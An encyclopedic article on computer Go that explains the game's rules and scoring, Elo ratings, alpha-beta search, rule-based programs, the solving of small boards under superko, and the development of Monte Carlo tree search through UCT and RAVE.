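# Computer Go from tree search to AlphaGo, and how AlphaGo's successors were beaten

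## The game of Go and what a program must do to play it

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that play Go, a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago and is most popular in East Asia. Programs took much longer to master Go than chess. The chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, when Go programs still lost to ordinary amateurs. Monte Carlo tree search, a 2006 method that judges moves partly by playing many quick random games, brought Go programs to strong amateur level. AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built by adding neural networks to that search, beat the best professionals in 2016 and 2017. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but other developers rebuilt its design in open programs, which turned out to have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues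 (2023) trained opponents that beat KataGo, the strongest public program at the time, but lose to human amateurs.

### Stones, capture and life

Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid, and Black goes first. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture them. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) summarises the Chinese rules, under which capture depends on liberties. A liberty is an empty point next to a stone along a grid line, not diagonally. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and one in the corner has two. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group (also called a "chain" or "string") and share their liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board.

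A player may not fill the last liberty of their own group unless the move captures enemy stones. This rule determines which groups can survive. If a black group encloses only one empty point, called an eye, White can fill all the liberties on the outside and then capture the group by playing in the eye, its last liberty. If the group has two separate eyes, a white stone in either one captures nothing, because the other eye is still a liberty, so both moves are illegal. White can never capture such a group, and players call it alive. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, but players usually leave it on the board because nobody gains by capturing it. In a standoff called seki, two opposing groups without two eyes both survive because whoever attacks first loses their own stones.

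Ladders are the simplest case of a fight that reaches across the board. Suppose a white stone has one liberty left, and White extends onto it to form a group with two. Black fills one, White must extend again, and the chase zigzags diagonally towards the far side. If it reaches the edge, White runs out of liberties and loses the whole group. If it first meets another white stone, White connects to it and escapes, leaving Black with a trail of weak stones to defend. A stone fifteen lines away can therefore decide the outcome. Human players learn early to check the diagonal. A program that searches only a few moves ahead, or considers only nearby stones, gets ladders wrong.

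In a ko, Black captures a single stone and White could immediately capture the stone that took it, restoring the earlier position. The simple ko rule, used in Japan, forbids this immediate recapture, so White must play elsewhere first. Longer cycles are still possible, for instance with three kos on the board, and under Japanese rules such a game ends without a result. Superko prevents these cycles by forbidding any repetition of an earlier position. Chinese tournaments normally use the simple ko rule whatever the written rules say, according to KataGo's rules page, but superko is popular among programmers. Under superko, the legal moves depend on the history of the game as well as the stones on the board.

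The University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* shows most of this in a complete game on a board of four points, here called a1, a2, b1 and b2.

1. Black plays a2.
2. White plays b2.
3. Black plays a1.
4. White plays b1, the last liberty of the two black stones, and captures them.
5. Black plays a2 again.
6. White plays a1 and captures that stone too.

If Black played at a2 again, it would capture all three white stones but leave a single black stone at a2, repeating the position after the first move. Superko forbids this, so Black has to pass. White also passes, and the game ends.

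### Counting the score

Two passes in a row end a game. Under area scoring, a player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and a point for each empty point that only their stones surround. White won the small game above by four points, with three stones and one empty point to Black's zero. White also receives a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second. On the full board it is often 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a draw. Japanese players use territory scoring, which counts captured stones instead of surviving ones and usually gives a result within a point of area scoring.

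At the end of a game, people agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. A program needs a rule that works without agreement. The usual choice is the set of ten rules by John Tromp and Bill Taylor in *The game of Go*. In their basic form, every stone still on the board at the end counts as alive, and an empty point belongs to Black only if no path over empty points leads from it to a white stone. If Black surrounds a region of forty points with one hopeless white stone inside, two people would remove the stone and give Black forty points. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, Black gets nothing for the region and White gets one point for the stone if the empty points are all connected, because each of them then has a path to both colours.

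Black can avoid this by playing on and capturing the stone. The University of Alberta gives the example of a board of two rows and three columns with two black stones and one white stone. As the board stands, Black wins by 3. If the players agree that the white stone is dead, or if Black captures it, Black wins by 6. Area scoring makes this possible because a point in a player's territory is worth one whether it is empty or has their stone on it. A move there therefore doesn't lower their score. In *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, KataGo's developer, who writes as lightvector, gives this as the reason all major attempts to train neural networks for Go, including AlphaGo's, have used area scoring.

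Playing everything out takes a long time, though, so programs stop early. In the training games of Leela Zero and SAI, two open programs, the losing side usually resigns. According to *SAI* (2019), this is because two early passes would trigger a Tromp-Taylor count that is typically wrong. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo under modified rules that, before counting, remove enemy stones from areas whose surrounding groups would survive even if their owner always passed. Dead stones elsewhere still count, and one attack on KataGo worked by getting it to pass too soon.

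### Ranks, handicaps and ratings

Go players measure strength in kyu and dan. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then move to 1 dan and up to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Between amateurs, each rank of difference is worth roughly one handicap stone, which the weaker player puts on the board before play begins, so a 1 dan who gets two stones against a 3 dan should win about half the games. Professional ranks are much closer together. The European Go Federation (EGF) sets amateur ranks 100 rating points apart and professional ranks only 30, so all nine professional ranks span less than two and a half amateur ones.

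Researchers mostly report the strength of Go programs as Elo ratings. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* states that a lead of 400 points on this scale means ten-to-one odds of winning. In general, a lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400) to 1. A lead of 230 points therefore means odds of 10^0.575, or about 3.76 to 1, which gives a win rate of 3.76 / 4.76, or 79%. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, equates this gap with roughly one amateur dan rank on the online server KGS.

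European rating points differ from Elo points. A gap of 100 Elo points gives the stronger player 64% of the games, but a European 2 dan, rated 100 points above a 1 dan, should win about 73%. Any Elo scale also ranks players in a single order, which works only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C. Elo ratings can't represent a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the other.

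### Looking ahead

The obvious way for a program to choose a move is to try each one, then each reply, and so on, which produces a game tree. The current position is the root, every legal move is a branch, and the finished games are the leaves. Minimax is the rule for choosing a move from the tree on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself, so Black maximises the score and White minimises it.

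Here is a tree of two moves by two replies, with Black to play. The numbers are Black's final margin in points.

| Black's move | White's first reply | White's second reply | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12 | −5 | −5 |
| B | +2 | +3 | +2 |

If Black plays A, White chooses the second reply and wins by 5. If Black plays B, Black wins by at least 2, so Black should play B. A player who averaged the outcomes would prefer A, which averages 3.5 to B's 2.5, and would lose to a competent opponent.

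If a game lasts d moves and each turn offers b legal moves, the full game tree has about b^d leaves. Silver and colleagues estimate that b is about 35 and d about 80 in chess, and that b is about 250 and d about 150 in Go, which gives roughly 10^123 sequences of moves in chess and 10^360 in Go. There are far fewer different positions, because many sequences lead to the same one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) gives about 10^47 positions for chess and 10^170 for Go, and Tromp has calculated the exact number for Go.

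No computer can search either tree completely. Plaat estimates that a machine that spent a billionth of a second on each chess position would need 10^38 seconds. Chess programs therefore stopped the search after some number of moves and applied an evaluation function, which estimates who is ahead without playing on. Alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot change the minimax value, let them search deeper in the same time.

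### What a stone is worth

Go's size is probably not what made it hard for programs, because the methods of chess programs often work in shogi (Japanese chess), which is also much larger than chess. Plaat lists about 92 legal moves per turn and 10^71 positions for shogi. In both shogi and chess, the pieces have values that a program can add up. A side that is a queen ahead in chess, for example, is usually winning. The total does not reflect a capture that is about to happen, but a program can find it by searching a few moves ahead.

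Counting stones in Go is almost useless for judging who is ahead, since both players place one per turn and strong players rather seldom capture. A stone's value depends on whether its group lives. A living black group of ten stones around two eyes is worth twelve points to Black. If White can destroy one of the eyes and capture the group, those twelve points go to White, a swing of 24, yet the black stones look almost the same in both cases. Whether the group lives may depend on a ladder, and the ladder may depend on a stone in the opposite corner. The group next to it may live only if this one dies. An evaluation function for Go therefore has to work out the results of fights that a chess program would resolve by search.

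There are theoretical reasons to think no simple formula will do. Bläser and Czerner cite proofs that life-and-death problems and ladders are both PSPACE-complete when the board can be of any size. This means nobody knows a method for solving them whose running time stays manageable as the board grows, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. These results do not rule out good estimates on a 19×19 board. But according to Plaat, nobody found a hand-made rule that estimated territory well and quickly enough for a playing program, and the approach that had worked in chess produced only amateur play.

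### Learning an evaluation instead of writing one

The programs that mastered Go used neural networks, which learned to evaluate positions from examples. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and passes on the result, typically replacing a negative sum with zero. To train the network, a program feeds it an input with a known answer, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this millions of times. For Go, the input is a position, and the output can be a probability for each legal move (a policy network) or an estimate of the chance of winning (a value network).

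A convolutional network is a neural network for images and other grids. Its units each take input from a small patch, say three points by three, and the same weights apply to every patch, so the network can recognize a shape it learned in one corner of the board in the others. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo the board as a 19×19 image. Such a network needs multiple layers to relate distant stones. With three-by-three patches, each layer carries information one point further, so information takes eighteen layers to cross from one edge of the board to the other.

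Reinforcement learning trains a program without giving it the correct answers. In Plaat's definition, the learner acts in an environment, which returns a new state and a reward after each action, and it learns from the rewards which actions work best. For a Go program, the environment is the game and its opponent, which may be a copy of the program. The reward usually comes only at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is weak evidence about any one of 150 moves, because a won game may contain terrible ones, so the program needs a very large number of games to identify the good moves.

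## Programs built on hand-written rules and exhaustive search

Before programs could learn to evaluate Go positions, programmers had to write the evaluation rules by hand. According to *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001), Albert Zobrist's program of the late 1960s was the first to beat a human player, though that player was an absolute beginner. The program treated each stone as a source of influence that weakened with distance. Progress after that was slow. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, Jon Diamond's 1973 program played at about 20 to 25 kyu and was probably the first Go program to use alpha-beta search. Interim.2, which Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox described in 1978, searched selectively instead of over the full board and beat a 22 kyu player.

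By the 1990s there were commercial programs and regular tournaments. The strongest included David Fotland's Many Faces of Go and Chen Zhixing's HandTalk. GNU Go, a free program first released in 1989, won the Computer Olympiad in 2003 and 2006.

### Alpha-beta search

Alpha-beta finds the same move as minimax but skips replies that cannot affect the choice. It tracks two numbers, alpha, the result that Black can already be sure of, and beta, the result that White can hold Black to. Once beta is no higher than alpha, the program stops examining the position.

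In the earlier example, White's replies to Black's move A led to +12 and −5, and the replies to B led to +2 and +3. Suppose the program examines B first.

1. White would answer B with the reply that leads to +2, so Black is sure of at least 2. Alpha becomes 2.
2. The program turns to A and first tries the reply that leads to −5. Beta becomes −5 for this position.
3. Beta is now below alpha. Black will not choose A whatever the other reply leads to, so the program skips it.

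The program has examined three of the four final positions. It would have needed all four if it had started with A, so the saving depends on trying the best moves first. One good reply is enough to reject a move, so with perfect ordering the program can look at a single move on about every other turn. Plaat gives the number of final positions examined in this best case as b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where b is the number of moves per turn, d is the depth, and the brackets round d/2 up and down. This is roughly the square root of b^d.

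| Search | Chess (35 moves a turn) | Go (250 moves a turn) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 moves deep, nothing skipped | 1,500,625 | 3,906,250,000 |
| 4 moves deep, perfect ordering | 2,449 | 124,999 |
| 8 moves deep, perfect ordering | 3,001,249 | 7,812,499,999 |

Good chess programs come close to the best case. They search one move deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that did best in the previous search. They store these moves in a transposition table, which also saves them from searching a position again when they reach it by a different route. Zobrist invented the usual way of looking up positions in the table. The program assigns a random number to each combination of point and colour, then combines the numbers for all the stones into one code.

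Reducing the number of positions searched to its square root is not enough for Go. With perfect ordering, a program that examined a million positions a second for three minutes could look ten moves ahead in chess but only six in Go, where a ladder across the board takes dozens of moves. The program would also need a fast evaluation function for the end of each line, and Go had none. Bouzy and Cazenave considered counting stones and the empty points next to stones of only one colour. This is fast, but it gives the right result only after the players have filled in nearly everything. A program playing itself on the full board took about 720 moves to reach that point, whereas human games end after about 250.

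Bouzy and Cazenave also point out that programs were far weaker than people on a 9×9 board, where the game tree is smaller than in chess. Like the success of chess methods in shogi, this suggests that the size of the tree was not the main obstacle.

### Boards small enough to solve

On a very small board, a program can search to the end of the game and doesn't need to estimate who is ahead. It still helps to recognise early that a fight is over, because otherwise the program has to search every pointless invasion and capture. A test that Benson published in 1976 does this without guesswork by finding groups that the opponent can never capture, even if their owner passes on every turn. Programmers call these groups pass-alive.

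1. Divide the points without black stones into connected regions. A region may contain white stones.
2. Call a region vital to a black group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group.
3. Discard every black group that has fewer than two vital regions.
4. Discard every region that borders a discarded group, and return to step 3 until nothing changes.

The remaining groups are pass-alive for the same reason a group with two eyes is alive. White can never fill the last empty point in either vital region.

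A black group with two one-point eyes passes the test. Go players also consider a group around a row of four empty points alive, but it fails the test because the row is a single region and Black may have to answer an attack to divide it into two eyes. The test is therefore of little use for most groups until late in the game. Wang and colleagues later used it in a defence that stops KataGo from passing too soon.

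In 2003, van der Werf and colleagues solved the 5×5 board with MIGOS, an alpha-beta search program. With best play, Black wins all 25 points. Solving a board generally takes two proofs. For example, to show that the 5×6 board is worth 4 points to Black, a program must prove that Black wins with a komi of 3.5 and that White wins with a komi of 4.5. By 2009, MIGOS had solved most rectangular boards of up to 30 points, under a simple ko rule with special conventions for repeated positions.

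Superko makes this much harder because the legal moves depend on the history of the game, so a program cannot safely reuse the results in its transposition table. MIGOS solved the 4×4 board in 3.3 seconds under the simple rule but needed 1.1 hours under a form of superko.

*Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) presents a way to reuse most results. After a program proves that Black wins from a position, it may reach that position again by another route. The proof can fail if one of Black's moves in it would now repeat an earlier board. If one of White's moves would repeat a board, White has fewer options and the proof still holds. Checking Black's moves for repeats, along with two further conditions, reduced the work for the 3×7 board from 664 billion search steps to 112 million. The paper's solver, Sanko, proved the 5×5 result in about a minute and a half on a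 192-thread machine. The previous superko solution, from 2024, had taken 5.25 hours on a laptop.

These are some of the values they found in October 2026, next to those of MIGOS. Each is Black's winning margin with best play.

| Board | Simple ko (MIGOS) | Superko (Sanko) |
|---|---|---|
| 4×5 | 20 | 20 |
| 5×5 | 25 | 25 |
| 4×6 | 8 | 8 |
| 3×9 | 5 | 5 |
| 4×7 | 28 | 12 |
| 5×6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3×10 | at least 6 | 8 |

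On a 5×5 board, White cannot keep any group alive, so Black takes the whole board. With one more row, on 5×6, Black wins by only 4 points.

On the 4×7 board, the ko rule can decide whether Black captures everything. Black does so in the best line of play that MIGOS found, but Kharma and Schintke replayed that line under superko and found a better move for White near the end. If Black attacks anyway, White captures a stone in a ko, and superko forbids Black to recapture. Playing anywhere else would leave Black's own group with one liberty, so Black passes. White also passes, and the game ends with White's group still on the board. Under MIGOS's rules, Black's pass would have lifted the ban, and Black would have recaptured and then taken the group.

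Superko also affects Benson's test. The test shows that White can't capture Black's groups, but Black may still have to capture white stones inside the territory to get the points. In one nine-point example, the test would give Black the whole board. But Black has just passed, so White can pass too, ending the game at 3–3 and winning on komi. Sanko therefore uses a stricter version of the test and also checks the game's history. Even the rule that a player should never fill their own eye has exceptions. On a 1×12 board, one of Black's winning lines involves filling Black's own eye and losing three stones, because the sacrifice changes which positions can recur later.

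Searching a board takes about ten times as much work for every two or three points added. Kharma and Schintke estimate that the 6×6 board would take at least 10^14 search steps, or about 50 days on one of their machines. If the work kept growing at that rate, the full 19×19 board would take more than 10^100 times as long as the 5×6 board.

### The parts of a rule-based program

On the full board, programmers split the game into smaller problems and wrote a separate part of the program for each. GNU Go, Many Faces of Go and most competing programs had parts for reading out captures, estimating influence, judging life and death, and proposing moves. Bouzy and Cazenave describe how these parts worked together in most detail for Indigo, Bouzy's own program.

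Go players call working out a sequence of moves in advance "reading". Programs did this with small searches that each had one goal, such as capturing a particular group. Few moves matter to such a goal, so the search can go deep. In a ladder, each side has only one or two moves to consider, so a program can follow the ladder across the board, which a search of all legal moves could not do. Many Faces of Go had separate searches for capturing groups, connecting them, making eyes, and deciding whether groups lived.

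The program had to run each search twice, once with each side moving first, because the opponent might play elsewhere. Two black groups that share two liberties, for example, are usually as good as connected, because if White plays on one liberty, Black plays on the other. If two groups connect only when Black moves first, the program has found a move that may be worth playing. Programs treated securely connected groups as one unit, since they normally live or die together.

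Programs estimated influence to judge who was likely to control the open areas. In Go Intellect, another leading program, a stone's influence halved with every point of distance. In Many Faces of Go, it was proportional to one divided by the distance. If an empty point is two points from a black stone and four points from each of three white stones, the first formula gives Black 1/4 and White 3/16, so the point leans towards Black. The second gives Black 1/2 and White 3/4, so it leans towards White. Neither formula accounts for whether the stones are alive.

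For life-and-death analysis, Benson's test was too strict for most positions, so programmers relied on rules of thumb for counting eyes. According to one rule, an enclosed area with a boundary shorter than six had at most one eye, and one with a boundary longer than ten had at least two. Other rules covered particular shapes. For example, a group can live with four empty points in a row, but not with four in a square.

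Indigo classified a unit as dead if it had too few eyes and too little room to expand, could not connect to a friendly unit, and would lose the fight against every enemy neighbour even if it moved first. The program then changed the dead stones to the opponent's colour, merged them with the units around them, and looked for dead units again. When it found no more, it added up the points each side controlled. This evaluation was slow because, unlike in chess, the evaluation function itself had to call searches.

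Specialised programs could do better on isolated problems. Thomas Wolf's GoTools solved life-and-death problems at the level of a 5 dan amateur. But it needed a completely enclosed position with no more than thirteen empty points, and fights in real games rarely meet those conditions.

To choose a move, a program compared the board with a library of patterns, which were small arrangements of stones and empty points, each with a recommended move, such as one that extends a territory or cuts two groups apart. Other rules proposed moves to save weak groups or attack the opponent's. Go Intellect had about twenty such sources of moves and added up their recommendations with weights that depended on the state of the game. If one move scored far above the rest and passed a check for obvious errors, the program played it without searching. Otherwise it searched the few best candidates. HandTalk considered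 only about four moves and searched very little, while Go4++ tried about forty and chose the one with the best evaluation.

### How people beat them

The division into parts made these programs possible, but it also allowed one mistake to cause others. If a program wrongly classifies a living white group as dead, it counts the white stones as black and merges them with the black groups around them. A weak black group next to these stones may then look safe, so the program does not defend it, and White can capture it. Better influence estimates or patterns would not prevent this, because the error comes from the life-and-death analysis.

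A related weakness of local searches was that they treated fights in different parts of the board as independent, although a single move can affect two of them. A Black group may have two areas where it can make an eye, each safe if attacked separately. If White finds a move that threatens both at once, Black can save only one and the group dies. Programmers knew that the assumption was false, but they needed it to keep the searches small.

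Games between programs often hid these problems. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Müller (2001) analysed the deciding game of the 1999 Ing Cup, the leading computer tournament. Go4++ won the game against Goemate, HandTalk's successor. Both programs mostly surrounded territory and avoided fights, and Müller found few major mistakes.

Games against humans showed the programs' strength more clearly. The Ing Foundation, which ran the tournament, offered the winning program extra prize money if it beat strong young players in handicap games. In the later years these players were trainee professionals, about as strong as a 6 dan amateur. The following results come from computer-go.info, which collects results from computer Go events.

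| Year | Program | Handicap stones | Games won by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 | 3 of 3 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 | 0 of 3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 15 | 2 of 3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 13 | 2 of 3 |
| 1997 | HandTalk | 11 | 2 of 3 |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | 9 | 0 of 3 |
| 1999 | Go4++ | 9 | 0 of 3 |
| 2000 | Wulu | 9 | 0 of 3 |

The programs improved by about six stones between 1991 and 1997, then lost three years in a row with a nine-stone handicap. Even these results probably overstate the programs' strength, since the young players had little experience against them.

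At the US Go Congress in August 1998, Müller, a 6 dan amateur and computer Go researcher, gave Many Faces of Go a handicap of 29 stones and won by six points. The program won the Ing Cup a few months later. Müller first placed stones around the board to look for weaknesses, and the program defended well. Then he started a complicated ko fight in the bottom left corner and reduced one of the program's groups there to one eye. The program spent too many moves trying to rescue it. Later he cut off another group in the bottom right and killed it with a move that exploited a hidden connection between two eye areas that had each looked safe. Most of the program's moves were reasonable, but the two large captures were enough to overcome the handicap.

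Müller thought the program's main problem was that it kept fighting a stronger opponent instead of protecting its lead with slow, safe moves. That may explain this game, but HandTalk's quieter style was not enough either. The professional Janice Kim gave it a 25-stone handicap and still won, in a game that Müller's *Computer Go Game Records* dates to 1997.

Even a weak player could beat a program at a large handicap if they had time to study it. Jean-loup Gailly was a 5 kyu amateur, about ten ranks below the trainees who had lost to HandTalk at 13 and 11 stones. He had played many games against the program to find its weaknesses, and by 1998 he could beat it after giving it at least 17 stones (computer-go.info has 17 in its table and 20 in its text). Gailly used the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the tournament one, but according to computer-go.info his practice mattered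 more. The site estimates that playing the same program repeatedly can improve a person's results by nine stones or more. A player who found a position in which the program blundered could try to set it up again in the next game. This became harder after 2006, when programs began to evaluate positions with random playouts and no longer always made the same move.

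## Monte Carlo tree search and the programs of 2006 to 2015

Rule-based programs went wrong when they had to decide which groups were alive while the fights were still going on. If the game continues until every capture has happened, a program only has to count. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) proposed judging a position by finishing the game many times with random moves. Monte Carlo methods, named after the casino, estimate a quantity from random samples. Brügmann, a physicist, knew them from simulations of atoms and conceded that using them for Go might sound ridiculous.

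### Random games as an evaluation function

In its simplest form, the method takes each legal move in turn, plays many random games that start with it, and picks the move with the best average result. Both sides play equally badly in these games. A black group with plenty of room survives most of them, while one with few liberties and no space for eyes usually dies. The average therefore includes an estimate of life and death without a hand-written rule for it. The only Go knowledge the random players need is not to fill their own eyes. Otherwise they would destroy their own living groups and the games would hardly ever end.

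Brügmann's program Gobble played on a 9×9 board. In 10,000 random games from the empty board, Black's average margin was about 5 points for moves near the centre and only 1 or 2 points for the corners. Gobble had no rule about the centre and the edge, so the basic small-board principle of playing near the centre came from the results of the random games alone. Gobble played at about 25 kyu, better than a human beginner but well below Many Faces of Go.

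One limitation was computing power. The random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of playouts. According to Coulom's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, a program needs about 10,000 playouts to estimate a move's win rate to within 0.01. Brügmann's PC took around a minute to run several hundred. Ten years later, computers were fast enough for Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter to build the first competitive Go programs of this kind.

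The other limitation was that random playouts overrated moves with only one good reply. Suppose a black move wins against 49 of White's 50 replies and loses to the last one. A competent opponent would find that reply every time, but a random one plays it about once in fifty games, so the playouts give Black's move a win rate of about 98%. Faster computers could not fix this, because running more playouts makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

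### Growing a tree

To find White's good reply, the program has to keep statistics on the replies too. Bouzy had tried this with a shallow tree, but his program permanently removed moves that looked bad. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), Coulom argued that this was dangerous, because a move can look bad until the program discovers the strong follow-up. His program Crazy Stone gave unpromising moves fewer playouts but never ruled them out. He called the method Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a name that now covers a family of programs that all repeat the same four steps.

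1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root, the current position, and follows moves already in the tree. At each position it uses the statistics so far to choose a move, until it arrives at a position that is not in the tree yet.
2. **Expansion.** It adds this position to the tree.
3. **Playout.** It plays random moves from there to the end of the game and counts the score. It does not store these positions.
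4. **Backup.** It goes back along the path to the root, adds one visit to every position on it, and records who won.

The program does this thousands of times before each move. In the example with fifty replies, White's winning reply soon has a better record than the other 49, so the program selects it more and more often. Most playouts through Black's move then end in a loss for Black, and the move's win rate falls. The tree grows deep where the play is promising and stays shallow elsewhere. MCTS can stop at any moment with a usable estimate, whereas an alpha-beta search that runs out of time may not have examined some moves at all.

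Minimax values a position by its best move, whereas Monte Carlo tree search usually records the average result of the playouts through it. Coulom compared the two methods on 1,500 positions from Crazy Stone's games against itself. He ran a long search on each position and measured how far the estimates at each stage were from a better one based on twice as many playouts. After 128 playouts, using the value of the best-looking move overestimated the position by 37 points on average, since with so little data the best-looking move is usually just the luckiest. The plain average underestimated it by 3.3 points because it includes playouts through bad moves. After 262,144 playouts, these errors had fallen to 0.25 and 0.58 points. Crazy Stone used a mixture of the two, but later programs mostly kept the plain average, which approaches the minimax value as the best moves receive a growing share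 of the visits.

### Choosing which move to try next

Everything depends on the selection step. If the program always follows the move with the best record, it may abandon a good move after one unlucky playout. If it spreads its visits evenly, it wastes most of them. Also in 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, borrowed a solution from the mathematics of gambling. A gambler faces a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and has to find the best one without losing too much on the others. Kocsis and Szepesvári treated every position in the tree as such a row, with one machine for each legal move. Their method is called UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It selects the move with the highest value of

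win rate + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of those visits that went on to this move, and c is a constant. The win rate is that of the player whose turn it is. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as a move gets more visits and slowly grows while the program neglects it. Here are three moves in a position with 100 visits, with c = 1.

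| Move | Wins / visits | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 / 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 15 / 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C next. C has the worst record, but ten playouts are too few to be confident that it is bad. If C loses the next four playouts, its score drops to 0.86 and the program turns to B. With c = 0, it would have kept choosing A. When thinking time runs out, the program ignores the bonus and plays the move with the best win rate, which here is A. Many programs instead play the move with the most visits, because its record is the most reliable.

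Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of playouts grows. The proof had to account for the fact that a move's payout, unlike a slot machine's, changes during the search as the program finds better replies. They also tested UCT on artificial game trees with up to eight moves per turn and up to twenty turns. When they used playouts without a tree, the error rate levelled off while it was still substantial. UCT kept improving and did about as well as alpha-beta, needing about b^(d/2) playouts to find the right move, where b is the number of moves per turn and d is the depth.

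The guarantee has little practical use for Go, since b^(d/2) is about 10^180. A real program runs thousands or perhaps millions of playouts, far too few for the theorem to apply, so its strength depends on how good its estimates are after that many.

### The first results

MoGo, by Yizao Wang, Sylvain Gelly and colleagues, was the first Go program to use UCT. Crazy Stone originally averaged the margin in points over its playouts, but MoGo counted only wins and losses, which Wang and Gelly found much more robust (*Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*). Gelly and Silver (2011) explain in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* that a program that maximises its chance of winning takes risks when it is behind and plays calmly when it is ahead, even if the calm moves lose points. Müller had found Many Faces of Go lacking in this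 respect.

With purely random playouts, the new programs were roughly as strong as the best rule-based ones on the 9×9 board. Crazy Stone won 25% of its games against GNU Go with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. MoGo won 26% with five seconds per move, 42% with twenty and 52% with sixty. Both improved steadily with more time, whereas the older programs, according to Gelly and Silver, could not use extra time effectively.

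Coulom found that Crazy Stone's losses to GNU Go came mostly from long tactical sequences such as ladders, which GNU Go read without difficulty. Random playouts almost never follow a ladder to its end, so the tree has to contain the whole ladder before the playouts give the right result. Crazy Stone's wins came from better judgement of the whole board. *Crazy Stone wins First UEC Cup*, a report on a Japanese tournament in December 2007, describes the final as typical of games between Monte Carlo and classical programs. The classical program, Katsunari, held all four corners, but Crazy Stone killed Katsunari's group in the centre and won.

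Early results on the full 19×19 board were poor. At the 2006 Computer Olympiad, Crazy Stone won the gold medal on 9×9 but scored only 2 points from 10 games on 19×19, according to Game AI Forum's *Crazy Stone*. Coulom wrote that year that searching the whole board with a single tree did not seem reasonable at that size.

### Playouts with local patterns

Most moves in a random playout make no sense. If Black threatens to capture a large group, White probably plays somewhere else, and Black probably fails to capture it. Wang and Gelly made MoGo's playouts more realistic with a short list of rules, which the program checks in order after each move.

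1. If the last move left one of the player's own groups with a single liberty, play a move that saves it.
2. Otherwise, look at the eight points around the last move. If a move there fits one of a few three-by-three patterns, such as cutting two groups apart, play it.
3. Otherwise, capture something if possible.
4. Otherwise, play at random.

When several moves fit a rule, the program picks one at random. On a 9×9 board, with 70,000 playouts per move, MoGo's win rate against GNU Go rose from 41% to 80%, a gain of about 300 Elo points.

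The patterns were ordinary, but it was important that MoGo applied them only next to the last move. When Wang and Gelly let it look for the same patterns anywhere on the board, the playouts became less accurate. Their explanation is that answering each move locally produces a plausible sequence, even if the individual moves are not the best on the board.

Gelly and Silver report that a stronger playout player often makes the whole program weaker, so Brügmann's expectation that stronger players would make playouts more representative was only partly correct. A random player makes mistakes for both sides that tend to cancel out, whereas a better player may attack well but defend badly, which shifts every result in the same direction. Erica's developers therefore adjusted about 2,000 playout parameters for accuracy instead of strength, by bringing the average playout result closer to the result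 of a deep search. Erica won the full-board gold medal at the 2010 Computer Olympiad. Such adjustments never removed all systematic errors, and strong players could exploit the positions where those errors occurred.

### Sharing statistics between positions

Plain MCTS evaluates moves separately in each position. If a black move in the top right corner wins the game, the program has to rediscover this after each white move elsewhere. Brügmann's Gobble had avoided this problem with a shortcut, crediting a move with the result of every playout in which Black played on that point at any stage. Gelly and Silver built this into the tree as rapid action value estimation, or RAVE. For each move from a position in the tree, the program keeps two records, one for playouts in which the move came immediately and one for those in which the same player made it at any time from then on.

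The second record fills up much faster. In the table above, move C came immediately in only 10 of the 100 playouts. Suppose Black played on that point sooner or later in 80 of them and won 52. The direct win rate is 0.40 and the shared one is 0.65. RAVE combines them as

(1 − β) · direct win rate + β · shared win rate, where β = √(k / (3N + k))

and k is the number of visits at which the two count equally. With k = 1,000 and N = 100, β is about 0.88 and the estimate for C is 0.62, so C now looks better than A's direct record. By 10,000 visits, β has fallen to 0.18 and the direct record dominates.

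The weight has to fall because the shared record is often wrong. A move that saves a group is worth a great deal now and nothing once the group is dead. A distant stone that changes the outcome of a ladder can also change a move's value. But early in the search, a rough estimate is better than none. With 3,000 playouts per move on 9×9, RAVE raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 24% to between 50% and 60%, depending on k, a gain of 200 to 270 Elo points. A better formula for the weight later added 80 points on 9×9 and more than 100 on 19×19.

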